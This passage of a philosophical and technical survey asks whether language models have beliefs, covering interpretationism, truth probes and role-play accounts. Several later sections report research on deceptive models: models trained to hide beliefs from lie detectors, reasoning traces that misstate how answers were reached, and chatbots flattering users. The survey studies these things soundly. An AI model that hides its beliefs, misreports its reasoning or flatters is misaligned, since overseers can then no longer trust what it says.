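Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply interpretationism to ChatGPT in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025). They look for the theory of ChatGPT's beliefs and desires that best combines accuracy, precision and tractability, according to Berger and Dung's *Mask or Mind?* (2026). Roughly, a theory is accurate if its predictions come true, precise if it rules out a lot, and tractable if people can use it.

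To see how these pull against each other, suppose someone asks a chatbot whether they can stop taking an antibiotic after three days because they feel better. Here are three theories of what the chatbot wants:

- It wants to produce likely text. This may well be accurate, but to use it we would need to know which reply is likely, and that is what we were trying to find out.
- It wants to please the user. This is easy to use and quite precise, but it predicts that the chatbot will say yes, and a good chatbot usually won't.
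- It wants to be helpful, honest and harmless. This predicts that it will answer the question, explain the risks of stopping early and suggest checking with a doctor.

Goldstein and Lederman favour the last theory, but add that a prompt can give the chatbot further desires. They ascribe these desires to the instance. For example, if an airline instructs its chatbot to discuss only flights, an instance on the airline's website may want to steer the conversation back to flights, while another instance of the same model has no such desire.

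Developers also say they train assistants to be "helpful, honest and harmless", but an interpretationist can't infer a chatbot's desires from its developers' intentions alone. If training had produced a chatbot that lied whenever lying was easier, the best theory of its behaviour would not include a desire to be honest.

The theory explains refusals better than Frankish's proposal that a chatbot wants only to play the chat game. A chatbot that refuses to tell someone how to make a nerve agent breaks the game's rule about being informative, whereas a desire to be harmless explains the refusal. Frankish could add a rule against harmful replies, but the main difference between the two accounts would then be whether they use the term "rule" or "desire".

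The theory makes vaguer predictions when the desires conflict. Suppose someone shows a chatbot a weak poem and says their late father wrote it. A desire to be honest would lead the chatbot to criticise the poem, but a desire to do no harm may lead it to be tactful. To predict the reply, we need to know how strong each desire is. We could add weights for different situations, but that would make the theory harder to use. Chatbots also flatter people, and an interpretationist has to decide whether to treat the flattery as an exception or to add a desire to please. This is the choice between patterns that Dennett described, and the three criteria don't settle it unless we specify how much each one counts.

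The Darwin prompt raises another difficulty, because an instance that supposedly wants to be honest denies what it could explain. An interpretationist can reply that acting a part isn't dishonest when everyone knows about it, as when the user wrote the prompt. But if the user doesn't know there is a prompt, the interpretationist may have to conclude that the instruction outweighed the desire to be honest.

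### Quasi-belief

Chalmers defines "quasi-belief" for the many philosophers who reject interpretationism but would still like to discuss what a chatbot takes to be true. A system has a quasi-belief that p if its behaviour is interpretable, under an appropriate interpretation scheme, as that of something that believes p. He defines quasi-desire in the same way. An interpretationist would use the same words to define belief itself, but Chalmers is only introducing a term, so people can use it without accepting a theory of belief.

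Quasi-beliefs can still help explain behaviour. If a chatbot quasi-believes that a certain solution would help the user most, and quasi-desires to do whatever would help most, then other things being equal it will give that solution. Chalmers describes these states as easy to have. A robot vacuum cleaner with a map, for example, quasi-believes that the flat has a certain shape and quasi-desires to cover it.

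The definition doesn't specify which interpretation schemes are appropriate, so two people who accept it could disagree about what a given chatbot quasi-believes. Chalmers ascribes the quasi-beliefs to the conversation thread.

Chalmers argues that interpreting a chatbot requires only a core of consistency, in reply to the objection that chatbots are too unstable to interpret at all. On matters where a chatbot is inconsistent, it lacks quasi-beliefs. For example, a chatbot may name Paris as the capital of France however the question is asked, but give a different birth year for a minor poet each time. It would then have a quasi-belief about the capital but none about the poet's birth year. Chalmers thinks experience with current models shows that the core is fairly large. Researchers can check this claim by studying models' behaviour. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and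 Wilder, 2026) does so by testing whether a single inferred degree of belief predicts a model's answers to many different prompts.

In online discussions, some critics complain that the prefix "quasi-" makes a chatbot's states sound like slightly weaker versions of human beliefs. They think the resemblance may be close in one context and disappear in the next. One critic compares this to calling rationalisation "quasi-rationality". A person who invents excuses for a decision they have already made is doing something else that looks like reasoning, not reasoning slightly worse than usual. This critic would rather describe which of the usual consequences of belief are present in each context and which are missing.

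The complaint is a fair warning about how people may hear the word, but it doesn't count against the definition. Anyone who remembers that a vacuum cleaner has quasi-beliefs won't expect a chatbot with quasi-beliefs to be much like a person. The term causes trouble when people use it to answer the question it was meant to set aside, which is whether models have real beliefs. Saying that "models have only quasi-beliefs", for example, means that they don't have real ones, and that claim needs an argument even though it sounds cautious.

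Another critic points out that telling a chatbot to play a villain can immediately reverse its apparent beliefs, and doubts that anything so easily reversed is a psychological state. But as with the Darwin prompt, the instruction may have changed only what the chatbot quasi-desires.

### Dispositions and in-between cases

The critic who wants to track the consequences of belief one by one is close to Schwitzgebel's dispositionalism. He associates each belief with a cluster of dispositions to act, draw conclusions and feel things. To believe something is to match its cluster closely enough, allowing for mismatches that have an excuse, as when a spy denies knowing a secret he still believes.

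Schwitzgebel gives the example of Ben, who reads that a bridge on his way to work will be closed for a month. Ben accepts this and would tell anyone who asked, but the next morning he drives to the bridge anyway, and he keeps making the same mistake. He has some of the dispositions that go with believing the bridge is closed and lacks others. Schwitzgebel thinks that once we have said which ones he has, there is no further fact about whether he believes it.

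A coding assistant can be in a similar position if it warns the user that a function is obsolete and then uses that function in the next piece of code it writes. An interpretationist would look for the best overall theory of its behaviour, perhaps that the assistant believes the function is obsolete and has made a slip. Schwitzgebel could say that the assistant is in between believing this and not believing it, which avoids forcing a choice when the evidence is evenly divided. But the user can't predict from "it half believes this" when the assistant will use the function, so the useful part of his answer is the list of what the assistant is disposed to do in different situations.

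Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call dispositionalism wide if it counts dispositions to have feelings among those that make up belief, and narrow if it doesn't. Ruth Barcan Marcus held a narrow view, and Schwitzgebel holds a wide one. If language models feel nothing, then on Schwitzgebel's view they could at most be borderline believers, however closely their behaviour matched a believer's.

On the narrow view, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think some existing systems clearly qualify. They discuss Smallville, a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each resident is a program that stores its observations, goals and plans as English sentences and calls a language model to decide what to do next. One resident, which started with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, invited every other resident, asked what they would like to do there and worked their answers into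 its plans. A dispositionalist can say that it was disposed to act in ways that would make the party succeed if its beliefs were true. An interpretationist can add that without the goal, its many conversations that day would have little in common.

The programmers made this case easier by writing the goal into the system in plain English. Where a desire came from doesn't matter under either theory, so this is not an objection. But it makes Smallville a poor guide to an ordinary chatbot, which may contain no such sentence, so an observer would have to infer its desires.

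Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, also argues for treating belief as a matter of degree. He distinguishes "deep" psychological concepts, which apply only to things that work in the right way, from "shallow" ones such as belief and desire, which depend much less on how a thing works. On his view, language models may be minimal cognitive agents, with states that resemble belief to different degrees in several respects. He can therefore credit a chatbot with something like belief while still distinguishing it from both a person and a much simpler machine. But his view depends on belief being a shallow concept, which a representationalist would deny.

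### From a correct answer to a mind

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever think all this caution is unnecessary. In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), they defend the thesis that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent, with knowledge, beliefs, desires and plans. Much of their argument goes like this:

1. ChatGPT understands our questions and answers them.
2. Anything that reliably answers questions on a subject knows things about it, and anything that knows something believes it.
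3. Answering a question is an action, and anything that acts has intentions and goals.
4. Therefore, ChatGPT has knowledge, beliefs, intentions and goals.

Cappelen and Dever hold that behaviour is strong evidence of a mind. They are not interpretationists, because they don't claim that having a mind consists in behaving in a certain way. If we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand, we conclude that he is the murderer, even though an innocent man could be standing there. In the same way, they argue, the mere fact that something could talk like us without having a mind gives us no reason to doubt that ChatGPT has one.

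They defend the links between the steps by considering Adam, who accepts that a chatbot has told him the capital of Spain but denies that it knows the capital of Spain. Adam will find it hard to explain why teachers can use exams to discover what their students know, and he will be unable to explain why the chatbot keeps getting such questions right. This seems a good reply to Adam, but a sceptic would do better to reject the argument's first premise by denying that the chatbot has, in the full sense, answered anything.

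To support that claim, Cappelen and Dever argue that people are extremely good at telling which things have minds. We never think a pavement has beliefs, and the few people ELIZA fooled were not fooled for long. If pressed, Cappelen and Dever would put our reliability well above 99%. Many people have now talked with chatbots at length and judged that the chatbots understand them, so Cappelen and Dever conclude that we should agree unless there is contrary evidence.

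But we earned this record by judging people, animals, trees and refrigerators, none of which had learned from billions of human sentences to produce the signs by which we recognise a mind. Cappelen and Dever consider the worry that we detect minds only by detecting people. They reply that we readily ascribe thoughts to fictional creatures that look nothing like us. But this suggests that we go by what a creature says and does, and a chatbot has learned what to say from us. Shevlin adds that companies now design chatbots to seem human. Similarly, if we found Jones standing over the corpse on a film set, we would look more closely before calling the police. People's impressions of chatbots are some evidence of a mind, but much weaker than their impressions of each other.

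### The thermostat

A standard objection to interpretationism is that it implies that too many things have beliefs. We can predict that a thermostat will turn on the heating by supposing that it wants the room to be at 20 degrees and believes the room is at 18. If successful prediction is enough for belief, the thermostat has a belief.

Interpretationists can reply that prediction isn't enough, because talk of beliefs and desires must also explain the system better than other descriptions do. Lederman and Mahowald use a similar standard to reject the theory that an apple wants to reach the ground, which is about as simple as gravity but predicts less accurately what apples would do in other circumstances. For a thermostat, "it turns on the heating below 20 degrees" predicts everything that attributing a belief and a desire would, and is shorter, but nobody has a description like that for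 a chatbot.

This reply makes belief depend on what other descriptions exist. If scientists discovered a short formula that predicted everything a chatbot would write without mentioning beliefs, the interpretationist would have to conclude that the chatbot had never believed anything. The interpretationist would have to conclude the same about people if scientists found such a formula for them, and that is hard to accept.

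Dennett was also willing to accept that the thermostat has beliefs of a very thin kind. He imagined gradually giving it more ways to sense and heat the room. No single addition would suddenly turn it into a real believer. On this view, a thermostat differs from a person only in degree, although the difference is enormous.

A drawback of this view is that saying a chatbot has beliefs no longer means much. The important questions are how many it has and how they work together. A commenter on *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, an online essay in memory of Dennett, argues that we have one intentional stance for thermostats and another for people. Each comes with its own expectations, so we don't expect a thermostat that "wants" a warm room to be upset in a cold one. With language models, we are still learning which expectations to bring. If so, taking the intentional stance towards a new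 model will help us predict less than it seems to, at least until we have watched the model for a while.

### The machine that looks up every reply

Ned Block's objection, from 1981, is harder to answer. He imagined a machine, which philosophers call Blockhead, that can hold a sensible typed conversation for an hour. Its programmers have listed every opening remark a person could type in that time and chosen a sensible reply to each. They have done the same for everything the person could type next, and so on until the hour is up. When someone types a remark, the machine looks up the conversation so far in a table of these exchanges and prints the stored reply.

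Blockhead would talk as well as an intelligent person, so by the interpretationist's test it would seem to have many beliefs. But Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster, because the programmers did all the thinking when they filled in the table.

The Blockhead objection to interpretationism doesn't depend on whether anyone could build the machine. Interpretationism is a claim about what it is to have a belief, so if even an impossible machine would pass the test without believing anything, passing the test isn't what belief consists in. Blockhead's impossibility does show that a chatbot isn't Blockhead. If a person had only a thousand possible remarks to choose from at each turn, there would be 1,000 × 1,000 conversations after two turns and 10⁹⁰ after thirty, while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. No network could store a table of that size, so a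 network that converses well has to work out most of its replies in some way that takes less storage.

Cappelen and Dever avoid this problem because they treat behaviour only as evidence. They can agree that Blockhead has no mind and still take ordinary conversation as a sign of one, because nothing we meet will be a Blockhead. But this means giving up the interpretationist's account of what belief is, so when the evidence is mixed, they can't say, as Dennett can, that there may be nothing further to find out.

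An interpretationist could instead insist that Blockhead has beliefs. This keeps the theory simple, but it goes against most people's judgement and credits the machine with its programmers' thinking. Chalmers can avoid these problems by saying that Blockhead has only quasi-beliefs. But then a chatbot's quasi-beliefs don't show that it differs from Blockhead in any way that matters.

Schwitzgebel's wide dispositionalism can distinguish Blockhead from a person, since Blockhead presumably feels nothing and doesn't draw conclusions when it replies. If a chatbot also feels nothing, only an ability to draw conclusions would distinguish it from Blockhead. We can't tell from the chatbot's replies whether it has that ability, because Blockhead would reply just as well without it.

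The remaining option is to add a condition on how a system produces its behaviour, for example that it must work out its replies from stored information it can use in many different conversations. This condition excludes Blockhead and may well include language models. But an interpretationist who adds it can no longer hold that behaviour settles what a system believes, and would have to look inside the network to check whether it meets the condition.

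## The view that belief requires an internal state that does the work of belief

Representationalists hold that a model has a belief only if some internal state functions as that belief. Without such a state, they will deny that a coding assistant has a belief about the settings file, however well that belief would predict its commands.

The case of a horse called Clever Hans shows why predicting behavior well may not be enough to establish that something has beliefs. Hans answered sums by tapping his hoof, such as fourteen times for seven times two. Investigators tested him with blinkers, without a crowd and with different questioners, and found that his success depended on whether the questioner knew the answer, because he was picking up unintentional cues. Someone who thought Hans had beliefs about arithmetic would have predicted most of his taps correctly, even though he had no such beliefs.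 *Real Sparks of Artificial Intelligence and the Importance of Inner Interpretability* (Grzankowski, 2024) uses the case to argue that it matters how a system arrives at its answers.

An interpretationist can reply that the investigators exposed Hans by watching his behaviour in new situations. This is harder with a language model. Most of what people write about capital cities is true, so a network that tracked the truth about capitals would write much the same things as one that only tracked what people say about them. The two should differ on popular mistakes, such as the claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. But people have also written many corrections of that mistake, and a network that only tracked what people say could repeat those.

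Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, add that the usual ways of finding out what people think don't work on models. We can learn which of two things a person thinks is more likely by offering them a dollar for picking the right one, but a model can't collect the dollar and may not want it. Researchers can, however, read every activation in a network, change any of them and run the same conversation again, which nobody can do with a brain. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking for an internal representation of truth that marks claims as true or false and that the network uses to determine what to write.

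### How a truth probe works

Researchers usually look for such a representation with a truth probe, which they make as follows:

1. Write a large number of simple statements, about half of them true ("The city of Paris is in France") and half false ("The city of Denver is in Vietnam").
2. Run the network on each statement and record its activations at one layer, over the last word or the full stop. Information in these networks flows only forwards through a text, so earlier activations can't reflect the whole statement.
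3. Fit a classifier that takes the activations as input and predicts whether the statement is true. The classifier never receives the statement itself.
4. Test the classifier on statements about a different topic.

Suppose each recording consisted of only two numbers. We could then plot every statement as a dot on graph paper, and fitting the probe would mean drawing the straight line that best separates the true dots from the false ones. Real recordings contain thousands of numbers, but the most common kind of probe does the same thing in more dimensions. Its formula is

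p(x) = σ(w · x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here x is the list of activations and w is a list of weights of the same length. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results and adds a constant b. The logistic function σ turns the total into p, a number between 0 and 1. A total of 2 becomes about 0.88, a total of −2 becomes about 0.12, and a total of 0 becomes 0.5, the dividing line. Fitting the probe means adjusting w and b until p is close to 1 for the true statements and close to 0 for the false ones. Researchers call w a truth direction because moving the activations in that direction raises p.

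The value of p measures how confidently the probe predicts the label. The fitting procedure penalises only the probe's errors, so a p of 0.9 doesn't mean that the model's degree of belief is 90%.

### Early probes and the word "not"

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on five topics at a time, such as animals, cities and inventions, and found that they did well on a sixth. Collin Burns and colleagues had already tried to manage without labels. They used pairs consisting of a statement x⁺ and its negation x⁻. If a network represents one member of a pair as true, it should represent the other as false, so the two values of p should add up to 1. For each pair, their method tries to make this quantity small:

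(1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term penalises pairs that don't add up to 1. The second stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. The method never uses the right answers, but its accuracy was often above 80%. It was also slightly more accurate than the models' own answers, which suggested that a model sometimes represents a claim as false while writing that it is true. But accuracy was just 62.1% on GPT-J, the only model in the study with the same basic design as today's chat models.

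In *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) repeated both methods on Meta's LLaMA 30B, then negated statements such as "The earth orbits the sun" to get "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Five of six probes of Azaria and Mitchell's kind did worse than chance on the negated statements. Adding negated statements about another topic to the training data helped little. Probes of Burns's kind scored between 50% and 57%, where 50% is the lowest possible score. Some had just learned which sentence in each pair contained a negation. A probe that gives 1 to every sentence with "not" and 0 to every sentence without it satisfies the formula perfectly without tracking truth.

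Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, suggest that a failing probe might have detected how closely names are associated rather than whether a statement is true. In a list of affirmative statements about cities, the true ones are those that join closely associated names, such as "Beijing" and "China". "Beijing is not in China" joins the same names but is false. A probe that had picked up association would therefore get negations systematically wrong, which would explain scores below chance.

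Marks and Tegmark trained probes on statements together with their opposites, so that the probes could not rely on association to tell true statements from false ones. In the larger LLaMA-2 models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", correctly classified more than 95% of claims about the meanings of Spanish words. True comparisons of numbers and true translations have no obvious superficial feature in common.

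They also tested whether the models used what the probes had found. They showed a model some statements labeled TRUE or FALSE, followed by a new statement for it to label. While the model processed a false statement, they added the truth direction to its activations. They scored the effect from 0, for no change, to 1, if the model called false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. In one model, adding a direction found from statements about cities and the negations of those statements scored 0.85, and subtracting it from the activations for true statements scored 0.97. The model therefore relied on something along this direction, at least when its task was to judge statements.

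Later work dealt with negation more thoroughly. Lennart Bürger and colleagues, in *Truth is universal*, report a classifier that tells simple true and false statements apart with 94% accuracy. According to Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Bürger and colleagues found one direction for truth in general and another that depends on whether the statement contains a negation. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) infers from this that when a model gives a wrong answer, it may still have determined the right one in its early or middle layers. That would explain some errors well, but we would also need to know whether the later layers use what the probe detects.

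### Four conditions

Herrmann and Levinstein responded to the failures of early probes by setting out four conditions that an internal state should meet to count as a belief. A state can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy requires that what we read off the network is mostly true on matters where the model should know the answer. We credit systems with beliefs partly to explain why they succeed, and mostly false beliefs wouldn't explain that. Davidson's interpreter assumes for a similar reason that speakers are mostly right. Researchers test for accuracy using settled facts, and the probes that scored 50% to 57% on LLaMA fail this test. Researchers can't use a claim such as "Keynesian economics is broadly correct" because nobody can label it with confidence, although we would like to know what a model thinks about claims of this kind.

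Coherence requires that the beliefs fit together. If a network represents "Paris is in France" as true, it should represent the negation as false, and it should assign the same truth value to "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". Researchers can test this without knowing whether the statements are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" should still add up to 1. Azaria and Mitchell's probes fail this requirement because they often classify a statement and its negation the same way.

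Uniformity requires that one method of reading a network's beliefs work for every subject. Researchers test this by training a probe on some subjects and applying it to others. Marks and Tegmark found a failure in the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model. Its direction from false to true for statements of the form "x is larger than y" was the opposite of its direction for "x is smaller than y". In the 70-billion-parameter model the two directions lined up. Uniformity seems the least convincing of the four as a condition on belief. If someone's brain stored beliefs about faces in one way and beliefs about numbers in another, they would still have both. Herrmann and Levinstein partly accept this. They call the condition pragmatic, and say that a network that tracked truth in different ways for different subjects would have beliefs in some sense but no single representation of them.

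The use requirement is that the network uses the state as a believer would use a belief. Suppose a model is told that it is raining and asked to choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple, and it recommends the umbrella. Researchers could shift its activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards those it has for false sentences. If it then recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that belief.

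Othello-GPT, a small network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, illustrates how a state could fail this test. They trained probes to tell from the network's activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, and the probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that a powerful enough probe might have learned the rules, recovered the list of moves from the activations and worked out the board from them. In that case the probe would represent the board, but the network might not. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) describes the evidence against this. When researchers edited the activations so that a black piece read as white, the network chose moves that suited the edited board.

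Testing whether a system uses a belief is harder than testing whether it uses a representation of a board position, because what a system does with a belief depends on what it wants. Honest and deceptive models would both do better with true beliefs, but they would write opposite things. A representationalist who tests for use therefore has to guess what the system wants, just as an interpretationist does.

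In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) applied all four conditions to models of the standard design. They trained linear probes on the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer updates and passes on, and separately on single attention heads, many of which work in parallel in each layer. Large models did well on accuracy. They also met the use condition, since pushing activations along a probe's direction reliably changed the models' later behavior. Probes trained on varied data found directions that held across subjects, as uniformity requires. Coherence was only moderate. The results were most encouraging for single heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have beliefs on some standard accounts, such as minimal functionalism, which requires only that a state perform certain basic functions.

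This is a much better result than the early probes gave, but the verdicts on uniformity and coherence need some care. A single probe trained on many subjects could succeed by adding a direction that works for cities to another that works for numbers, so uniformity is convincing only if the probe also works on subjects it wasn't trained on. There is also no agreed level of coherence at which a state becomes a belief, and even people's beliefs aren't perfectly coherent.

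All four conditions concern a single moment, whereas people's beliefs usually survive learning something new. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a way to measure this stability in models. It uses a probe from Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), which classifies statements as true, false or neither. Without the third option, the probe would have to classify "The number of stars is even" as true or false, although the model presumably has no view. The method first uses the probe to identify what a model believes, then measures how strongly the probe supports each belief on the supposition of other claims that the model doesn't disbelieve.

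### Representing and acting

Goldstein and Levinstein give separate verdicts on whether models represent the world and whether they are disposed to act. For representation, they take five conditions from competing theories:

- internal states carry information about the world;
- these states cause the system's behaviour;
- reasoning with them follows patterns familiar from human thought;
- their structure mirrors that of the things they represent, as when a network's representations of colours stand in the same relations as the colours do;
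- some process of selection, such as evolution or training, gave rise to them.

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet all five, so whichever theory is right, models represent the world.

Goldstein and Levinstein don't conclude that models have beliefs, because nearly every theory of belief also requires dispositions to act. A street map carries information about a city and mirrors its structure, but it has no such dispositions. They ask whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained by the model promoting goals. They find models' game play suggestive but leave the question open.

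Their second verdict limits what Mendozza and Søgaard's experiment can establish. If changing a network's activations changes what it writes, the state helps cause the writing. But representationalists who think of belief as a guide to getting what one wants also need the writing to serve some goal of the network's, and that doesn't follow from the experiment.

### A log of a network's thoughts

Chalmers wants to learn much more about a network than whether it represents a given claim as true. His programme, which he calls propositional interpretability, aims to explain a system by its attitudes to propositions, such as believing that it is raining or wanting it to rain. The main challenge is to build a system he calls a thought logger, which would take a full description of a network's computations and list the network's attitudes as they arise. For a network playing chess, the log might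 record the goal of winning, then a judgement, with a confidence of 0.8, that moving the queen to a certain square will win, and then the goal of making that move.

To build one, researchers would need to identify whole propositions, because a network that represents "kill" and "humans" might be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. They would also need to identify the attitude, since believing that a war has started is very different from wanting one to start. Finally, they would need a theory of what gives an internal state its content. Most theories appeal to what normally causes the state, what the state causes, or both.

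Existing methods each supply part of this. A standard truth probe needs statements that people have already labelled, and it doesn't detect goals. Researchers have also edited a network so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Its advice to people who wanted to see the tower was then to fly to Rome, but its completion of "Rome has a tower called" didn't mention the Eiffel Tower. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into millions of features without anyone specifying them in advance, but it mostly finds concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, rather than propositions. The reasoning that some models write out before answering consists of sentences, but it is often an inaccurate account of how they reached the answer. A method by Jiahai Feng and colleagues is perhaps the closest to a thought logger. It uses one probe for names, another for countries and a third to match names with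 countries, so it can read off that Greg lives in Italy.

Chalmers expects the programme to take decades. As with quasi-beliefs, he defines the attitudes so broadly that researchers can start without deciding whether models have minds. As a result, even a complete log wouldn't show whether its entries were real beliefs.

### What else a probe might be tracking

The most serious objection to truth probes is that they may detect something that correlates with truth in the statements researchers use. Researchers can fit and test probes only on statements they can label with confidence, and the true ones also tend to be likely as text, widely believed, and what a user expects. Researchers can distinguish truth from these other properties only by including cases where they don't coincide.

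Likelihood is the easiest to separate from truth. After "The city of Paris is not in", the most likely country is France, which makes the statement false. Marks and Tegmark found that truth and likelihood were negatively correlated (r = −0.63) in their negated statements about cities. They also trained probes to tell likely from unlikely endings in text that made no factual claims. These probes did worse than chance on statements where truth and likelihood differed, whereas probes trained on truth could do well. So the networks represent something relevant to truth besides likelihood. However, adding the likelihood direction to a model's activations was also quite effective at making it label false statements as true, with a score of 0.70 in one case. Marks and Tegmark could not explain this, though they note that truth and likelihood almost coincided in the statements they used for that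 test.

Consensus is much harder to rule out. Marks and Tegmark admit that their simple, uncontroversial statements can't distinguish truth from what people commonly believe. Testing a probe on popular misconceptions would help, but Friedman and Duede point out that the probe might instead be detecting what experts widely believe. Truths on which no expert has an opinion could rule that out. Probably nobody has ever written that 48,213 + 7,906 = 56,119, so a probe that classified such sums correctly, on a model able to do them, couldn't be detecting agreement about them. Statements about the current conversation, such as which folder a file is in, would also work.

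A second experiment would use interventions. A person can know that most people believe something and still think it false, and the two thoughts affect behavior differently. If a network also represents truth and consensus separately, then pushing the consensus direction for the claim about the Great Wall should change its predictions of what people would say in a survey, and pushing the truth direction should change its advice to an astronaut who wants to photograph the wall from the Moon. If a single direction controlled both the predictions and the advice, it would be hard to maintain that the network has beliefs rather than just keeping track of what people say.

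Friedman and Duede also raise the possibility that models accept claims without believing them. Accepting a claim means treating it as good enough to act on. A builder who thinks a delivery will probably arrive on Friday may still plan as though it won't, because a delay would be expensive. Belief should depend only on the evidence, but what we accept varies with the stakes. An experiment to distinguish the two would keep the evidence fixed, raise the stakes and check whether the model's internal state changes. Friedman and Duede think probes are too coarse to do this alone and must be combined with behavioural tests in many contexts.

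If researchers fit a probe only while a model is giving the answers its instructions require, and those answers are always true, the probe may learn to detect the required answer instead of the true one. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows that such a probe can fail in a new context even though the activations still contain information about what is true. A probe separated true from false perfectly in the final layer of the main model tested when its training data also included contexts in which the true and required answers differed. This required more data and labelled examples of the competing possibilities, so it works only for confusions that researchers have thought of.

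It would help to have models whose beliefs researchers already knew. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 models to hide beliefs that they revealed only in their written reasoning, and tested four lie detectors on them. The detectors that used activations or token probabilities did much worse on these models than on models that were only prompted to lie. The one detector that still did well read the written reasoning, which Cooney had also used to check the beliefs, so its success is partly a result of the test's design. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

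When a model plays a character, a probe might also be tracking what the character would say. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probes they applied to characters like Darwin may track coherence or likelihood rather than belief. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues collected 8,916 answers from three models playing characters who reject established facts, such as a conspiracy theorist. They compared correct and incorrect answers given under the same instructions, so that a probe couldn't succeed just by detecting which character was speaking. They tested eight probes, and many failed.

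## The view that beliefs belong to a character the model plays

Some people think the network has no opinions of its own. In their view, it generates characters that have beliefs, or at least appear to, but it isn't any of these characters. Researchers who probe a model while it plays a conspiracy theorist, by contrast, are looking for an opinion that belongs to the network rather than to the character.

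### The network as a simulator

*Simulators* (2022), an influential online essay by a writer who uses the name Janus, calls a language model a simulator and the characters it writes simulacra. It compares the model to the laws of physics, which govern a rock and two people playing chess alike and don't favour either player. Janus had in mind models such as GPT-3, trained only to predict text. Given the opening of a story about a smuggler, such a model can write sensible plans for getting across the border and equally sensible plans for the border guard. It may also have the smuggler make a fatal mistake if such stories usually end that way. When the scene changes, the smuggler disappears and the model writes for someone else. The smuggler wants to get across the border, but it would be odd to say that the network does.

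Janus also proposes the prediction orthogonality thesis, which holds that a model trained to predict can simulate agents that pursue any goals with any degree of skill, up to the limit of the model's own power. This follows if agents can combine any goal with any level of intelligence, and if a good enough predictor can predict any of them. A model that is very good at predicting chess games should therefore write bad moves for a beginner. Similarly, the fact that a network writes well for a greedy character does not show that the network is greedy.

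Something similar seems true of belief. To continue a flat-earther's speech, a network needs information about what flat-earthers think, but it doesn't have to share their beliefs.

The comparison with physics works less well here, because the laws of physics don't contain the fact that Paris is in France, while a network's weights do store it in some form. Every character who knows some geography draws on that stored fact. So the network might have some beliefs of its own, even though it needn't share its characters' beliefs. Critics also warn that the word "simulator" can mislead people into picturing a miniature world of characters inside the network, when the software is actually extending a text one step at a time.

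### Twenty questions

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) give a similar account of chatbots. They compare a chatbot to an improviser, who hasn't studied a part in advance. Early in a conversation, many characters would fit what the chatbot has written, and each new sentence rules some of them out. They say the chatbot maintains a "superposition" of characters, meaning a probability distribution over them.

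They explain this with the game of twenty questions:

1. The user asks the chatbot to think of an object without saying what it is.
2. The user asks yes-or-no questions, and the chatbot gives answers that are consistent with each other.
3. The user gives up and asks what the object was. The chatbot says, for example, that it was a kite.
4. The user presses the button that regenerates the last reply. Sometimes the chatbot now names a different object, such as a paper aeroplane, which fits all the earlier answers just as well.

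Someone who had thought of a kite would say "kite" every time. The text before the last reply is the same on both occasions, so the replies differ only because the software happened to draw a different token. At most, the network had made "kite" more likely than other answers, and no answer had been chosen beforehand.

So the chatbot didn't believe during the game that its object was a kite, but it may still have had other beliefs. A child who cheats at twenty questions by never choosing an object still has plenty of beliefs about kites. Regenerating an answer can also provide evidence for a belief, as when a chatbot names Paris as the capital of France every time.

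Shanahan and colleagues note that a chatbot could also fix the object by writing it in notes hidden from the user. Many chat systems now write out their reasoning before they reply. If the notes include the word "kite" and the software keeps them in the context, regenerating the last reply should produce "kite" again. The chatbot would then be like a player who has written the word on a slip of paper.

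The game matters more when we apply it to the characters themselves. Suppose a user chats with a character and then asks whether it would lie to protect a friend. The character says "yes", but when the user regenerates the reply, it says "no". Both answers fit everything the character had said, and before the question there was no fact about what it would do. Shanahan and colleagues were mainly discussing base models, but post-training makes a model's default character much more uniform, so we should expect fewer such reversals from the Assistant.

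They conclude that a chatbot is "role-play all the way down". They think it makes little sense to speak literally of its beliefs or intentions, so it can neither lie nor be honestly mistaken. In one of their examples, a chatbot was trained before Argentina won the football World Cup in 2022, and it can't search the web or find out the date. It says that the world champions are France, who won in 2018. A person who said this would have a false belief, but on their account the chatbot is playing a knowledgeable person from the standpoint of 2018.

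It's hard to see what the idea of role-play adds in this example. The chatbot would presumably name France however we phrased the question, and nothing else it does suggests that it has learned of Argentina's win. An interpretationist could say that it believes France are the champions. Describing the model as role-playing is more useful when it plays Darwin, because a model with the same weights will explain DNA in another conversation. According to Berger and Dung, Shanahan later suggested that intentional terms may be the best way to interpret some chatbots.

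### The persona selection model

Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, have turned these ideas into a more detailed account of chat models. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, make two main claims:

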